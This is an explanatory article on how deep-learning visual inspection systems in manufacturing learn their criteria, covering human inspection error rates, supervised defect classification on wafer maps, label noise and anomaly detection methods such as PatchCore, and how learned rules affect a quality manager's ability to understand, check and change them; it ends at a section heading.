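# How deep-learning visual inspection learns its own rules, and what this does to human oversight

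## Visual inspection with written rules and with learned rules

Visual inspection means examining the appearance of a part, product or structure to decide whether it is acceptable and, if not, what is wrong with it. Manufacturers use it at almost every stage, from raw castings to finished goods. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Smart Quality Inspection for Manufacturing* divides the work into four steps: present the item, search it for flaws, decide whether a flaw puts it outside the specification, then accept or reject it. In *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, Judi See, Colin Drury and colleagues (2017) say that searching and deciding are the hard steps.

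A person can do this inspection by eye. Conventional machine vision photographs the item under controlled light and applies written rules, which are criteria that an engineer has put into the software, such as a maximum length for a scratch. Deep learning also starts from a photograph, but feeds it to a neural network, a large mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training on example images sets the weights, without anyone writing them. The resulting function from image to verdict is a learned rule.

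### How well people inspect unaided

An inspection can make two kinds of error. A false accept is a defective item that passes, and a false reject is a good item that fails. The more familiar terms "false positive" and "false negative" are ambiguous here, because people disagree about whether a positive result means a defect or a pass. *Comparing visual inspection methods for parenteral products in hospital pharmacy* (Jambon, Forat and colleagues, 2024) uses both conventions. In its equations, a false positive is a bad vial rated good, but the percentages in its results are correct only if a false positive is a good vial rated bad.

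General descriptions of visual inspection often cite rates of 23% for false accepts and 2% for false rejects. Both figures come from a single experiment at IBM, which Schoonard, Gould and Miller (1973) published in *Studies of Visual Inspection*. Nine women, each with at least six months' experience, inspected integrated circuit chips through a microscope at their normal pace of a few seconds per chip, making 7,128 judgments in total. The experimenters had assembled a sample in which 18% of the chips had defects, ranging from obvious to subtle. The miss rate depended heavily on the kind of defect, at about 6% for insufficient clearance at the chip's edge and 56% for features that touched or had narrowed where they should not. Some of the error was disagreement about where the line between good and defective chips lay. When the experimenters dropped 27 borderline chips out of 990, false accepts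 fell to 16.5% and false rejects to 1.8%.

*Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (Judi See, 2015) describes a larger and more recent study with different results, in which 82 inspectors in the American nuclear weapons enterprise examined 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They accepted 15% of the defective parts and rejected 35% of the good ones. The two error rates have to be considered together. If 100 of 10,000 parts were defective, the IBM inspectors would pass 23 bad parts and scrap about 200 good ones, while the weapons inspectors would pass 15 bad parts and scrap nearly 3,500 good ones.

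Other figures are broadly similar. See, Drury and colleagues give 20% to 30% as the typical error rate for complex inspection tasks, with misses more common than false alarms. *Improving Manufacturing Applications of Machine Learning by Understanding Defect Classification* states that people find 50% to 80% of defective machined products, and that most factories are probably near the bottom of that range because they do not pay for the training. *Comparative Analysis of Human Operators and Advanced Technologies in the Visual Inspection* (2022) reports that 50 practitioners inspecting aircraft engine blades were right 76.2% of the time from photographs and 84.0% of the time when they held the blade.

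People also shift their standards without noticing. *An industrial study of the effects of feedback and fault density* (1973) followed inspectors of glass items in a factory for ten months. The inspectors caught a smaller share of the faults when the incoming glass had fewer of them, apparently because they were trying to keep a constant percentage of bad items leaving the line. When they received faster feedback on their performance, they missed half as many faults.

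### One scratch, two rules

Take a polished steel part and a drawing that allows no scratch longer than 2 mm. (The numbers here are invented, but the procedure is ordinary.)

An engineer who writes the rule first places the lamp so that the polished surface reflects light into the camera and a scratch, which scatters light, appears dark. Each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 255, and she counts any pixel below 90 as part of a mark. The software joins neighbouring dark pixels and measures the length of each mark. She knows from a calibration target that 20 pixels cover a millimetre, so she enters the 2 mm limit as 40 pixels. The machine then rejects a part with a mark of 52 pixels, or 2.6 mm.

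Anyone who asks why the part was rejected can be told that its mark measures 2.6 mm and the limit is 2 mm. They can check the measurement under a microscope. If the customer later decides to accept marks up to 3 mm, the engineer changes one number, knowing in advance that marks between 2 and 3 mm will now pass and nothing else will change.

The rule is also crude. A 3 mm streak of oil counts as a scratch, while a 2.6 mm scratch with a glint in the middle registers as two 1.3 mm marks and passes. If the lamp ages and the picture darkens, good parts start to fail in large numbers. Conventional systems do fail this way in practice. The automated machine in the study by Jambon and colleagues spun a vial, took 40 successive pictures and looked for anything that moved against the fixed background. It got 22% of its inspections wrong on 50 ml vials and 75% on 10 ml vials. Three trained people made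 no errors, although their result looks better than it should because the vials came from the same collection they had trained with. But the researchers could go through the machine's images and identify air bubbles at the surface of the liquid as the probable cause of some of the false rejects.

For the learned rule, the team collects photographs of parts, and people label each one "good" or "scratched". Training adjusts the network's weights so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The network then gives the new part a score, say 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team has set the threshold, the score at which the system switches from accepting to rejecting, at 0.5, so the machine rejects the part.

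An engineer with enough patience could repeat every multiplication and addition that produced the 0.87. But the weights are a very long list of numbers, and none of them stands for length, for 2 mm or for "scratch", so the list contains no reason that a customer or a quality manager could dispute.

With a learned rule, to make the customer's change from 2 mm to 3 mm, the team has to find the images with marks between 2 and 3 mm, relabel them and retrain the model. They then have to test it again, because the new weights may alter verdicts unrelated to the change. Raising the threshold instead would let through more of everything with a middling score, including unacceptable short, deep scratches.

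### Why industry moved anyway

The written rule for the scratch worked because somebody could define a scratch as dark and longer than 2 mm. Many surfaces, such as cast metal, brushed steel and wood, allow no such definition because they have harmless texture that is as dark and as long as a defect. Experienced inspectors can tell the two apart, but they usually can't express how in numbers. *Real-Time Surgical Instrument Defect Detection via Non-Destructive Testing* (2025) notes that thresholding and edge detection struggle with changing light, reflective surfaces and complicated defect shapes. In an intermediate approach, engineers designed the features (measurable patterns such as texture statistics) and an algorithm learned only the boundary between good and bad. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes this approach as a partial improvement that still depends on feature design and on tuning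 for each application. Deep-learning systems learn the features in training as well.

In Pharmaceutical Manufacturer's *Is automated quality inspection easier than you think?*, the automation company OMRON promotes systems that learn from product images and can handle defects that vary in appearance, without an explicit rule for each type. This is a sales claim, though a plausible one. *VitaTouch* (2026) still lists two older difficulties, changing illumination and reflections, among the weaknesses of purely visual inspection, even when it uses deep learning.

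Written rules remain better than learned ones wherever the specification is already a number. A learned rule would need many images to approximate what the drawing states exactly about a hole's diameter, the presence of a screw, or the number of pins on a connector. Written rules are also better where the standard differs from one part of the surface to another for reasons that the image doesn't show. Quality Magazine gives the example of surface classes. The customer will certainly see a class A surface but cannot see a class C surface, so the same scratch may be a reason to reject the part if it is on the first and irrelevant if it is on the second.

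*Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (Krishnaraj and Chopade, 2026) describes a system that uses both learned and written rules to inspect fuel injector needles in series production at Bosch in India. Two cameras photograph each needle from 18 angles. One neural network outlines marks on the seat, which contains the sealing line, and another classifies images of the shaft as good or bad. Ten written rules then determine which seat marks matter. A single mark smaller than 18 by 18 pixels is acceptable on the sealing line, but two are not. The limit is 28 by 28 pixels elsewhere on the lower seat, and 40 by 30 for grinding marks. These limits come from existing manufacturing standards, converted from millimetres to pixels.

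Krishnaraj and Chopade tried the system on 380 needles, 104 of them defective. When a single detection in any picture was enough to reject a needle, the system caught all 104 but also rejected 57.6% of the good needles, about 159 of 276. When the ten rules were applied to the same outputs from the same networks, the system still caught all 104, and false rejects fell to 10.9%, about 30 needles.

The comparison is less unfavorable to the written rules than it looks. With 36 pictures per needle, a false alarm in only 2.4% of pictures would reject 58% of good needles if the alarms were independent, so the starting point combined the results from the pictures very crudely. A result of 104 out of 104 is also compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%. Bosch does not share the data, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

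Still, the design restores much of the oversight that was lost with the learned rule. A quality manager can see that the system rejected a needle because a mark on the sealing line exceeded 18 pixels, and can change that limit. But the manager cannot trace how the network drew the box whose size the rule compares with the limit, or why it assigned the category "grinding mark". The ten rules can only keep or discard what the network has found, so they cannot catch a crack that it misses. The shaft also has no written limits.

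### "Without human intervention"

Automated inspection systems often reach a verdict without human intervention. But the common claim that they run without it is mostly false over the life of a system, as a list of the choices people make shows.

| Choice | With a written rule | With a learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, lens, lighting | People make it | People make it |
| Example images | People pick some to try out the limits | People pick the training set, often hundreds or thousands of images |
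| Labels | The rule needs none | People attach them |
| The criterion | An engineer writes it | Training produces it |
| Where to cut off | People set a limit, for instance in millimetres | People set a threshold on a score |
| What a rejection sets off | People decide | People decide |

Some of these choices matter more than they seem to. The labels often come from the same inspectors who miss a fifth or more of the defects, and the model is trained as if their mistakes were correct. The threshold sets the trade-off between false accepts and false rejects. Lowering it means rejecting more bad parts, but also more good ones.

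The consequence of a rejection can be expensive. NPR's *'It can outthink me'* (2026) visited a GE Appliances plant in Georgia where cameras with AI software watch the assembly lines. If one picks up an anomaly, such as the wrong gasket on an oven, the system stops that part of the line and plays AC/DC until somebody comes running. A stopped line costs $300 to $500 a minute, according to the company's vice president of manufacturing. Somebody decided that an anomaly was worth that. (NPR gives no error rates for the cameras, so the story is evidence that plants use such systems and not that the systems are accurate.)

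With learned rules, people give up direct control of only one item in the table, but that item is the criterion for what counts as a defect. They still influence the criterion through the images and labels, but they do not choose it, because many different rules can fit the same labels and training settles on one without anyone comparing the alternatives.

### Three things an overseer can lose

Human oversight is the ability of a responsible person to understand, check, overrule and stop a system. In an audit, someone other than the system checks what it decided and on what grounds. Drury has described auditing as inspection applied to systems, and the description fits because auditors, like inspectors, can pass what is faulty and reject what is sound. A learned rule can damage oversight in three ways, which have different remedies.

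One loss is that nobody can say what about the part produced the 0.87. This is what people usually mean by "black box", but it is less specific to machines than the phrase suggests. The IBM inspectors had a written criterion for missing solder, which limited the lost volume of tiny hemispheres on the chip. It took an informal test with photographs of borderline chips for Schoonard and colleagues to discover that people were judging by diameter instead. The difference is large, since a hemisphere that shrinks by 20% in diameter loses almost half its volume, and the people tested accepted 86% of the bad chips.

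Another problem is that people may be unable to check a verdict, whether or not they understand how the network reached it. The scratched steel part is easy to check by measuring the scratch, even if nobody understands the network. A blemish that only experienced inspectors can recognise is much harder to check, because the verdict can only be compared with another inspector's opinion. In practice, rejected parts collect in a bin, where somebody can look at them and overrule the machine, but accepted parts leave. Nobody who could correct a false accept will see it unless the factory deliberately pulls some accepted parts back.

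The last problem is being unable to change the rule. An engineer who discovers that her inspectors are judging by diameter can tell them so, and she can edit a written limit in a minute. To change a learned rule, she needs new labels, training and tests. She also needs the training images, which a factory that buys a finished model may not have. The study of engine blades included a commercial AI prototype that outsiders had developed and trained, which the researchers treated as a black box. They could check its results against the inspectors' decisions, but they could not correct the prototype.

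## Learning defect categories from labelled images

The network that gave the scratched steel part a score of 0.87 learned from images that people had labelled, a procedure called supervised training. The same procedure works for any number of categories, so a network can also learn to name the type of defect. Factories want this information because it helps them find the cause.

One example is the semiconductor wafer, a disc of silicon that carries many chips. A wafer map is a grid showing which chips failed their tests, and a network handles it in the same way as a photograph. According to *Bridging Quantum Computing Paradigms toward Semiconductor Yield* (2026), a line of failed chips suggests that a robot arm or a polishing step scratched the wafer, while a cluster on one arc of the edge suggests uneven heating. *Wafer Map Failure Pattern Recognition and Similarity Ranking for Large-Scale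 Data Sets* (Wu, Jang and Chen, 2015) introduced the WM-811K dataset, which is still the standard test for classifying these patterns. It holds 811,457 maps from real production. Experts sorted 172,950 of them into nine classes: eight failure patterns and "none", which means that any failed chips form no systematic pattern.

### From image to scores

In *Hidden Clues in WM-811K*, Tolani (2026) trained a network on the eight failure patterns. The network is small enough to follow from end to end. Its input is a 160 by 160 grid with two numbers, or channels, at each position. One records whether there is a chip at that position, and the other records whether the chip failed.

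The first layer applies filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, here 3 by 3 for each channel, that slides across the image. At every position (i, j) it multiplies each weight *w* by the image value *x* beneath it, adds up the products and adds a constant *b*:

$$z(i,j) = b + \sum_{c}\sum_{u=-1}^{1}\sum_{v=-1}^{1} w_{c,u,v}\, x_c(i+u,\, j+v)$$

This operation, called convolution, gives convolutional networks their name. The network then replaces negative results with zero. Suppose a filter has a weight of 1 along one diagonal of the "failed" channel and −0.5 everywhere else in that channel. Three failed chips along that diagonal give 3, a single failed chip in the middle gives 1, and a solid block of nine failures gives 0, so the filter responds most strongly to diagonal lines. In a real network, the weights start as random numbers and training changes them, without anyone entering the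 values by hand.

Tolani's first layer has 16 filters, so it produces 16 grids, called feature maps. The second layer runs its own filters over all 16 maps at once, so it can respond to combinations of simple patterns. After every second layer, the network keeps only the largest number in each 2 by 2 block, which halves the width of the maps. After eight convolutional layers and four halvings, the network has 128 maps of 10 by 10 numbers. Each of those numbers depends on a patch of the original image 76 positions wide, large enough to contain a long scratch or much of a ring. The last two layers combine all 12,800 numbers into 256, and those into eight scores, one per category.

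The scores can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to one, which people usually read as probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the score for category *k*. The network's answer is the category with the largest $p_k$.

### One training step

Suppose a network with three categories scores a photograph that a person has labelled "stain". It gives 2 for scratch, 1 for stain and 0 for good. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that total gives the probabilities in the table.

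| Category | Score | Probability | Target from the label | Gradient on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | +0.67 |
| Stain | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | −0.76 |
| Good | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | +0.09 |

The loss measures how badly the output fits the label. Classifiers generally use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labelled category *y*:

$$L = -\ln p_y$$

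Here the loss is −ln 0.245, or about 1.41. It would be close to zero if the network had been nearly certain of "stain", and it grows without limit as the probability assigned to "stain" approaches zero.

The gradient measures how the loss would change if a score rose slightly. For softmax with cross-entropy, it is the probability minus the target, $p_k - t_k$. To reduce the loss, a score should fall if its gradient is positive and rise if it is negative. If training could subtract the gradients from the scores directly, the scores would become 1.33, 1.76 and −0.09. The probability of "stain" would rise to 0.55 and the loss would drop to 0.60.

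Training can change only the weights, so the computer works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the loss. It then moves every weight *w* a little way against its own gradient:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The step size η is the learning rate. Suppose a feature in the last layer has the value 0.8 for this photograph. The gradient on the weight connecting it to the stain score is −0.755 × 0.8, or about −0.60. With a learning rate of 0.01, that weight rises by 0.006, and the weight connecting the same feature to the scratch score falls by 0.005.

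This procedure is gradient descent. Tolani used a common variant, with 64 maps per step and up to 40 passes through about 13,600 training maps, which is about 8,500 steps at most. Training stopped early if eight passes brought no improvement.

This procedure does not check why a feature appears with a label. The feature with the value 0.8 might measure the dull patch that a stain leaves, or a reflection that happened to be in the same photograph, and its weight rises by 0.006 either way. If it measures the reflection, later steps will keep raising the weight if reflections appear mostly in pictures of stains, but will tend to cancel the increase if they appear equally often with every label.

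### Starting from general photographs

Few factories have enough pictures of defects to train a large network from random weights, because most of what they make is good. Engineers usually use transfer learning instead. They take a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled general photographs, replace its last layer with one for their own categories, and continue training on their own images. Because the early filters for edges and textures remain useful, a modest number of images of steel or plastic surfaces is enough to adapt the rest.

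*RobustDefect-LLM* did this with four convolutional networks and 1,799 images of six kinds of defect in steel. The best network misclassified two of 270 test images. Transfer matters more for some network designs than for others. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) trained a vision transformer from scratch on 3,748 images to separate good objects from defective ones. It reached a balanced accuracy of only 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

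A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers. In every layer, each patch then draws on the others through an operation called attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

*Q*, *K* and *V* are three versions of the patches' numbers, each computed with its own learned weights, and *d* is the length of the lists in *Q* and *K*. The product of *Q* and *K* measures how relevant each patch is to every other patch. Softmax turns these measurements into proportions, and each patch takes a blend of the values in *V* in those proportions. A convolutional network is built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, while a plain transformer has to learn this from the images. The scores, the loss and gradient descent work the same way in both.

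Convolutional networks were the standard choice in the 2010s and are still used. The four designs in *RobustDefect-LLM* date from 2015 to 2019. Jia and colleagues compared two convolutional networks with two transformers, and the older convolutional type performed better on wafer maps without any pretraining. The choice of network may matter less than the data. In *Model-Centric or Data-Centric Approach?*, López de la Rosa, Gómez-Sirvent and colleagues (2026) trained a basic, a lightweight and a deep convolutional network on the same kind of steel images, and concluded that the quality and quantity of the data had much more influence than the model.

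### Why 95% can be a poor result

The class counts in *Wafer Map Defect Classification Using Autoencoder-Based Data Augmentation and Convolutional Neural Network* (2024) add up to 25,519 maps with a failure pattern. The other 147,431 labelled maps are "none". A program that always answered "none" would be right on 85.2% of the labelled maps without finding a single pattern. The rare classes hardly affect overall accuracy. Near-full, in which almost every chip has failed, has only 149 maps, so a network could get all of them wrong and lose less than a tenth of a percentage point.

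Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of maps that the network gets right in each of the nine classes, so the program that always answers "none" scores 11%. The results of Jia and colleagues, each an average over three training runs, show how much the choice of measure matters.

| Network | Type | Weights | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | Convolutional | 7.0 million | 96.2% | 90.1% |
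| ResNet18 with attention modules | Convolutional | 11.2 million | 95.7% | 90.1% |
| Swin-Tiny | Transformer with local windows | 27.5 million | 95.3% | 82.2% |
| ViT-Tiny | Plain transformer | 5.4 million | 92.8% | 79.9% |

Swin-Tiny has nearly the same accuracy as ResNet18. Its balanced accuracy is eight points lower because it misclassifies more of the maps with uncommon patterns, which are the ones an engineer needs the system for.

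Macro-F1 is another common measure. For each class, precision is the share of the network's answers that are right, and recall is the share of the true cases it finds. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes. Macro-F1 also penalises a network that finds every scratch but labels too many other things as scratches.

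### What people supply and what training settles

People chose the list of categories, and they could have chosen a different one. *Wafer defect pattern labeling and recognition* describes training a model on the labelled WM-811K maps, leaving out questionable ones, and then using it to classify the unlabelled maps. A second algorithm, which needs no labels, searched for further patterns among the maps that the model could not classify properly. The developers defined five more pattern types in this way, for a total of 14. *WaferSAGE* (2026) reports distinct clusters inside single WM-811K categories, which could be finer subtypes or wrong labels.

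A network can only assign images to the categories it was trained on. *Reducing defect rates in smart manufacturing processes* describes networks that sort automotive tow hooks into four defect classes, based on defects people had observed in production, and one class for intact hooks. The best network reached 100% accuracy on these five classes. But softmax divides all the probability among them, so the network would still assign a hook with an unlisted defect to one of the five, possibly the intact class. The steel network in *RobustDefect-LLM* has no category for faultless steel because its training set contains no images of it.

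People also decide how much each mistake counts. Tolani gave errors on rarer classes more weight, so a mistake on a Near-full map counts about 65 times as much as one on a map with Edge-Ring, the most common failure pattern.

Training determines which features separate the categories. To test what information a network could learn from, Tolani prepared four versions of every wafer map and trained the same kind of network on each version. The first version showed only the chip layout, with every failure erased. The second restored the right number of failures but scattered them at random. The third also put the right number at each approximate distance from the centre, and the fourth was the original map. Macro-F1 rose from 0.38 on the first version to 0.58, 0.74 and 0.86 on the second, third and fourth.

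The 0.38 is surprising because those maps showed no failures. Edge-Ring, a band of failures around the rim, reached an F1 of 0.90 from the layout alone. Tolani suggests that certain layouts are associated with manufacturing processes prone to certain defects. If so, a network can do well by recognising the product instead of the defect. Near-full rose from 0.05 to 0.95 once the number of failures was included. Scratch depended most on exact positions, rising from 0.35 to 0.70 only in the last step.

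The experiment used separate networks, so it shows which clues are available in the data but not which ones the network trained on original maps used. That network might have ignored the layout, but the label "Edge-Ring" did not require it to, and a network that relied heavily on the layout would have matched most of the Edge-Ring labels.

### Learning from wrong labels

Labels also carry over the labellers' errors. Tolani found three pairs of identical wafer maps with different labels, and no network can get both maps in such a pair right. Other collections have had larger problems. In *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), several non-experts marked defects on the same images of civil infrastructure. Their recognition quality, a measure of how often they marked the same defects, was 25%. Where they found the same defect, their outlines overlapped fairly well, at 68%, so they mainly disagreed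 about whether there was a defect. *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing* (2025) reports a review of 635 borderline images of used parts that changed 106 labels, or one in six. The rate for clear cases was presumably much lower.

Missing labels also harm training. *Active Verification for Missing-Annotation-Aware Tiny Surface Defect Detection in Resistors* reports visible defects that nobody had marked in a set of resistor images. Training treats these defects as background, so the network is trained to detect some marks and ignore nearly identical ones.

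Even transfer learning starts from imperfect labels. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) report in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that most work with ImageNet still uses its original 2012 labels, despite repeated reports of errors. They corrected labels for the images used to check models, so they do not measure how much error passes into an inspection network.

A wrong label can have a strong effect because of how the loss function works. Suppose that a network correctly gives "scratch" a probability of 0.99. If the image is labelled "scratch", the gradient on the scratch score is −0.01 and the weights barely change. If the image is wrongly labelled "stain", the gradient is +0.99, about a hundred times as large. A network with millions of weights can eventually fit such labels by memorising the images one by one. *Mixed-type defect pattern recognition in noisy labeled wafer bin maps* (Kim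 and Kim, 2024) notes that convolutional networks with the standard loss easily overfit mislabelled wafer maps in this way.

Moderate amounts of random labelling error do little damage in the available measurements. *Unification of Closed-Open Industrial Detection Scenarios* (2026) reports that 5% random label noise lowered a defect detector's average precision, a score between 0 and 1, by only 0.006. In *A Survey of Un-, Weakly-, and Semi-Supervised Learning Methods*, Simmler, Sager and colleagues (2021) flipped growing shares of the labels in a real quality-control task with two categories. Performance held up when fewer than 20% of the labels were wrong, but was no better than guessing once more than 30% were. These thresholds come from one task and may be higher or lower for other data.

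The mistakes made by inspectors at IBM would make about 6% of the labels wrong, which looks harmless compared with that limit. The inspectors missed 23% of the defective chips, but only 18% of the chips were defective, and they rejected only 2% of the good ones.

People make systematic mistakes when they label images. The IBM inspectors missed some kinds of defect far more often than others, and when people judged missing solder by its diameter instead of its volume, they erred in the same direction each time. Random labelling errors largely cancel out over thousands of images, but a network will learn a consistent error. If the same people label the test set, the network's error will then be scored as correct.

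Training on more images does not solve the problem of mislabelling. Kang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Vision in Smart Manufacturing*, prove that the error in a network's estimate of the probability of a defect can be split into two terms. One shrinks as the number of training images grows, and the other depends on the rate of mislabelling. They advise manufacturers to buy better cameras if people are mislabelling images because they cannot see the defects clearly, and otherwise not to assume that higher resolution is worth the money.

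### Why nobody can read the rule from the weights

The four networks of Jia and colleagues each have between 5.4 million and 27.5 million weights. A person reading one weight per second without a break would need 62 days for the smallest network and 318 days for the largest. Software can search a list that long, so length is not the main obstacle.

The 40 in the written rule for scratches was a length in pixels, wherever anyone found it. A weight of 0.3 in the sixth layer of a network says only how strongly one feature map contributes to another at a certain offset, and what those maps respond to depends on all the layers before them. Features do not correspond neatly to defects either. Jia and colleagues point out that hundreds of feature maps in a convolutional network respond to different patterns at the same time, and that nothing in the network singles out the places in the image that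 decided the verdict. (Heat maps are an attempt to reconstruct this afterwards.)

Different sets of weights can also encode the same rule. Tolani trained each network from three different sets of random starting weights, and macro-F1 on the original maps varied by only about 0.01 around its average. Even a single trained network's weights can be rearranged without changing any output, by reordering the 16 filters in Tolani's first layer and reordering the connections to the next layer to match. There are about 21 trillion ways to do this in the first layer alone. An auditor who compared two of these versions weight by weight could find differences throughout those layers, even though both would give the same verdict on every wafer.

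## Learning what is normal from faultless parts alone

The wafer and steel networks could recognise only defects that people had already photographed and labelled, and many factories lack such photographs. Vision Systems Design's *Next-Gen Machine Vision* (2026), written by an intern at the inspection company SwitchOn, gives the example of a plant that makes 1,000 units a day, about one of them defective. Collecting several hundred labelled examples in several categories there takes months. A product not yet in production has no defective examples at all. *From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) adds that identifying every kind of defect before production starts is hardly possible.

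Good parts are plentiful, so engineers often train on them alone, an approach called anomaly detection. The system gives each new image an anomaly score, which measures how far the image differs from the faultless examples, and rejects the part if the score is above a threshold. Researchers call the training "unsupervised" because it needs no labelled defects, although someone still has to decide that the training parts are good.

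A classifier has to put a tow hook with an unlisted defect into one of its existing classes, whereas an anomaly detector can reject the hook simply because it looks unusual. But the detector has no representation of a defect, so a crack, a greasy fingerprint and a new supplier's slightly duller finish all produce the same kind of score, a measure of how unusual the part looks.

Heckler-Kram and colleagues divide the methods into three broad families, which differ in how they measure departure from normal: reconstruction, teacher-student networks (also called distillation), and memory banks.

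### Reconstructing the part

An autoencoder is a network that learns to output a copy of its own input. An encoder *E* compresses the image *x* into a short list of numbers *z*, and a decoder *D* rebuilds the image from that list:

$$\hat{x} = D(E(x)) = D(z)$$

Because *z* is much shorter than *x*, the network cannot simply pass the image through. In Bergmann, Löwe and colleagues (2018), *Improving Unsupervised Defect Segmentation by Applying Structural Similarity To Autoencoders*, the encoder takes a 128 by 128 greyscale image, which is 16,384 numbers, and shrinks it to a single list through nine convolutional layers. The decoder runs through the same layers in reverse. Training uses gradient descent, as before, but the loss is now the difference between the input and the copy, summed over all pixels:

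$$L = \sum_{r,c} \left(x(r,c) - \hat{x}(r,c)\right)^2$$

Because the decoder was trained only on good parts, it can rebuild good surfaces and little else, so it tends to replace a scratch with ordinary surface. If a normal pixel has a brightness of 200 and the copy has 197, the squared difference is 9. If a pixel on a scratch has a brightness of 60 and the copy has 190, the squared difference is 16,900. The squared differences across the image form a map of where the part differs from normal, and their average or maximum can serve as the anomaly score.

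Comparing pixels causes both false alarms and missed defects. If the decoder draws an edge one pixel too far to the left, the differences along that edge are large even though the part is sound. A defect that changes a surface's pattern but not its brightness produces only small differences, even when the decoder removes it. Bergmann and colleagues therefore compared small windows of the images, using a measure called structural similarity that combines average brightness, contrast and pattern. This greatly improved results on woven fabrics and a material made of nanofibres.

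### Teacher and student networks

*Uninformed Students* (Bergmann, Fauser and colleagues, 2019) compares descriptions of the image instead of pixels. A teacher network is first trained on pieces of ImageNet photographs. For every pixel, it outputs a list of numbers describing the square around that pixel. The teacher's weights then stay fixed while several student networks with the same design, each starting from different random weights, are trained to reproduce its lists using only images of good parts.

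On a normal surface, the students' output is close to the teacher's. On a scratch, the teacher still produces a description, but the students have had no training on anything similar and usually get it wrong. The error at each pixel is the squared distance between the teacher's list *t* and the average of the *M* students' lists:

$$e = \left\lVert \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} s_i - t \right\rVert^2$$

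If each network output only two numbers, the teacher might output (3, 1) on a good patch and the students an average of (2.9, 1.1), for an error of 0.02. On a scratch, the teacher might output (0, 4) and the students an average of (2, 2), for an error of 8. The method also measures how much the students disagree. Because they started with different weights, they tend to agree where the training images constrained them and diverge elsewhere.

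### PatchCore

*Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) introduced PatchCore, which needs no training on the product. It stores descriptions of good parts in a list called a memory bank and checks how closely a new part matches them.

To build the bank, PatchCore feeds each 224 by 224 image of a good part into a network already trained on ImageNet and takes the numbers from two of its middle layers. The last layers would be less useful because they are specialised for naming everyday objects. This gives a grid of 28 by 28 patches, 784 in all, each with its own list of numbers. PatchCore averages each patch's list with those of its immediate neighbours so that a slight shift of the part matters less, then adds the lists to the bank. According to *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), a typical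 product with 200 to 300 training images yields about 200,000 lists.

Many of these patches are almost identical, so PatchCore keeps only a sample. It repeatedly picks the patch farthest from those it has already kept. This preserves rare but acceptable appearances, which a random sample would often lose. When Roth and colleagues kept only 1% of the patches, the time per image fell from 0.6 to 0.17 seconds with almost no loss in detection.

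To inspect a part, PatchCore computes the 784 patches *P* of its image and finds the distance from each one to the nearest patch in the bank *M*. The largest of these distances is the basis of the anomaly score:

$$s^* = \max_{p \in P}\; \min_{m \in M}\; \lVert p - m \rVert$$

A real patch is described by hundreds of numbers or more, but the calculation works the same way with two. Suppose the bank contains the points (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2).

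| Test patch | Distance to (1, 1) | Distance to (2, 1) | Distance to (1, 2) | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 1) | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| (4, 5) | 5.00 | 4.47 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

An image takes the score of its most abnormal patch, so an image containing both patches scores 4.24, even if 783 of its 784 patches are like the first one. This makes PatchCore sensitive to very small defects, but also to a single speck of dust.

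Roth and colleagues then multiply this distance by a weight. If *p\** is the test patch that set the score, *m\** is its nearest stored patch and *N* is a group of stored patches closest to *m\**, the weight is:

$$w = 1 - \frac{e^{\lVert p^* - m^* \rVert}}{\sum_{m \in N} e^{\lVert p^* - m \rVert}}$$

The weight is higher when *m\** is isolated in the bank, because a match with a rare patch is weaker evidence that the part is normal. In the example, with all three stored points in *N*, the weight is 0.77 and the final score is 3.28. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* omits the weight and averages the distances to the nine nearest patches, which also reduces the influence of any single stored patch.

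PatchCore lets an overseer examine and change more than a classifier does. An engineer can find the patch that set the score and, if the system has kept a record, the good part that supplied the nearest match. She can also change the rule without retraining, by adding patches from wrongly rejected parts to the memory bank. The 2026 paper on memory bank correction tests this with human feedback and reports that the benefit depends on how much of the product's normal appearance the bank was missing at first. She still cannot translate a distance of 4.24 into millimetres or any other property of the part, because the numbers in each patch come from a network that learned them from general photographs, and nobody chose them for inspecting steel.

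The memory bank is also very sensitive to mistakes in the choice of good parts. In supervised training, one wrong label among thousands has little effect. In PatchCore, if a scratched part is included among the good ones, patches showing the scratch can enter the bank, and later scratches like it will be at a distance close to zero. Thinning out the bank does not help, because it favours keeping unusual patches, and neither does the weight, because it multiplies a distance that is already tiny. Such mistakes are easy to make. If inspectors miss 23% of defects, as at IBM, and choose 200 parts they judge to be good from production that is 1% defective, there is more than a one-in-three chance that at least one of the 200 is defective.

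McIntosh and Albu (2026), in *BAAF*, describe a filter that removes defective images before training. It finds the large majority of them but misses defects that the underlying detector cannot distinguish from normal variation, which are also the defects that a clean training set would have helped least to detect.

### How a threshold becomes the acceptance criterion

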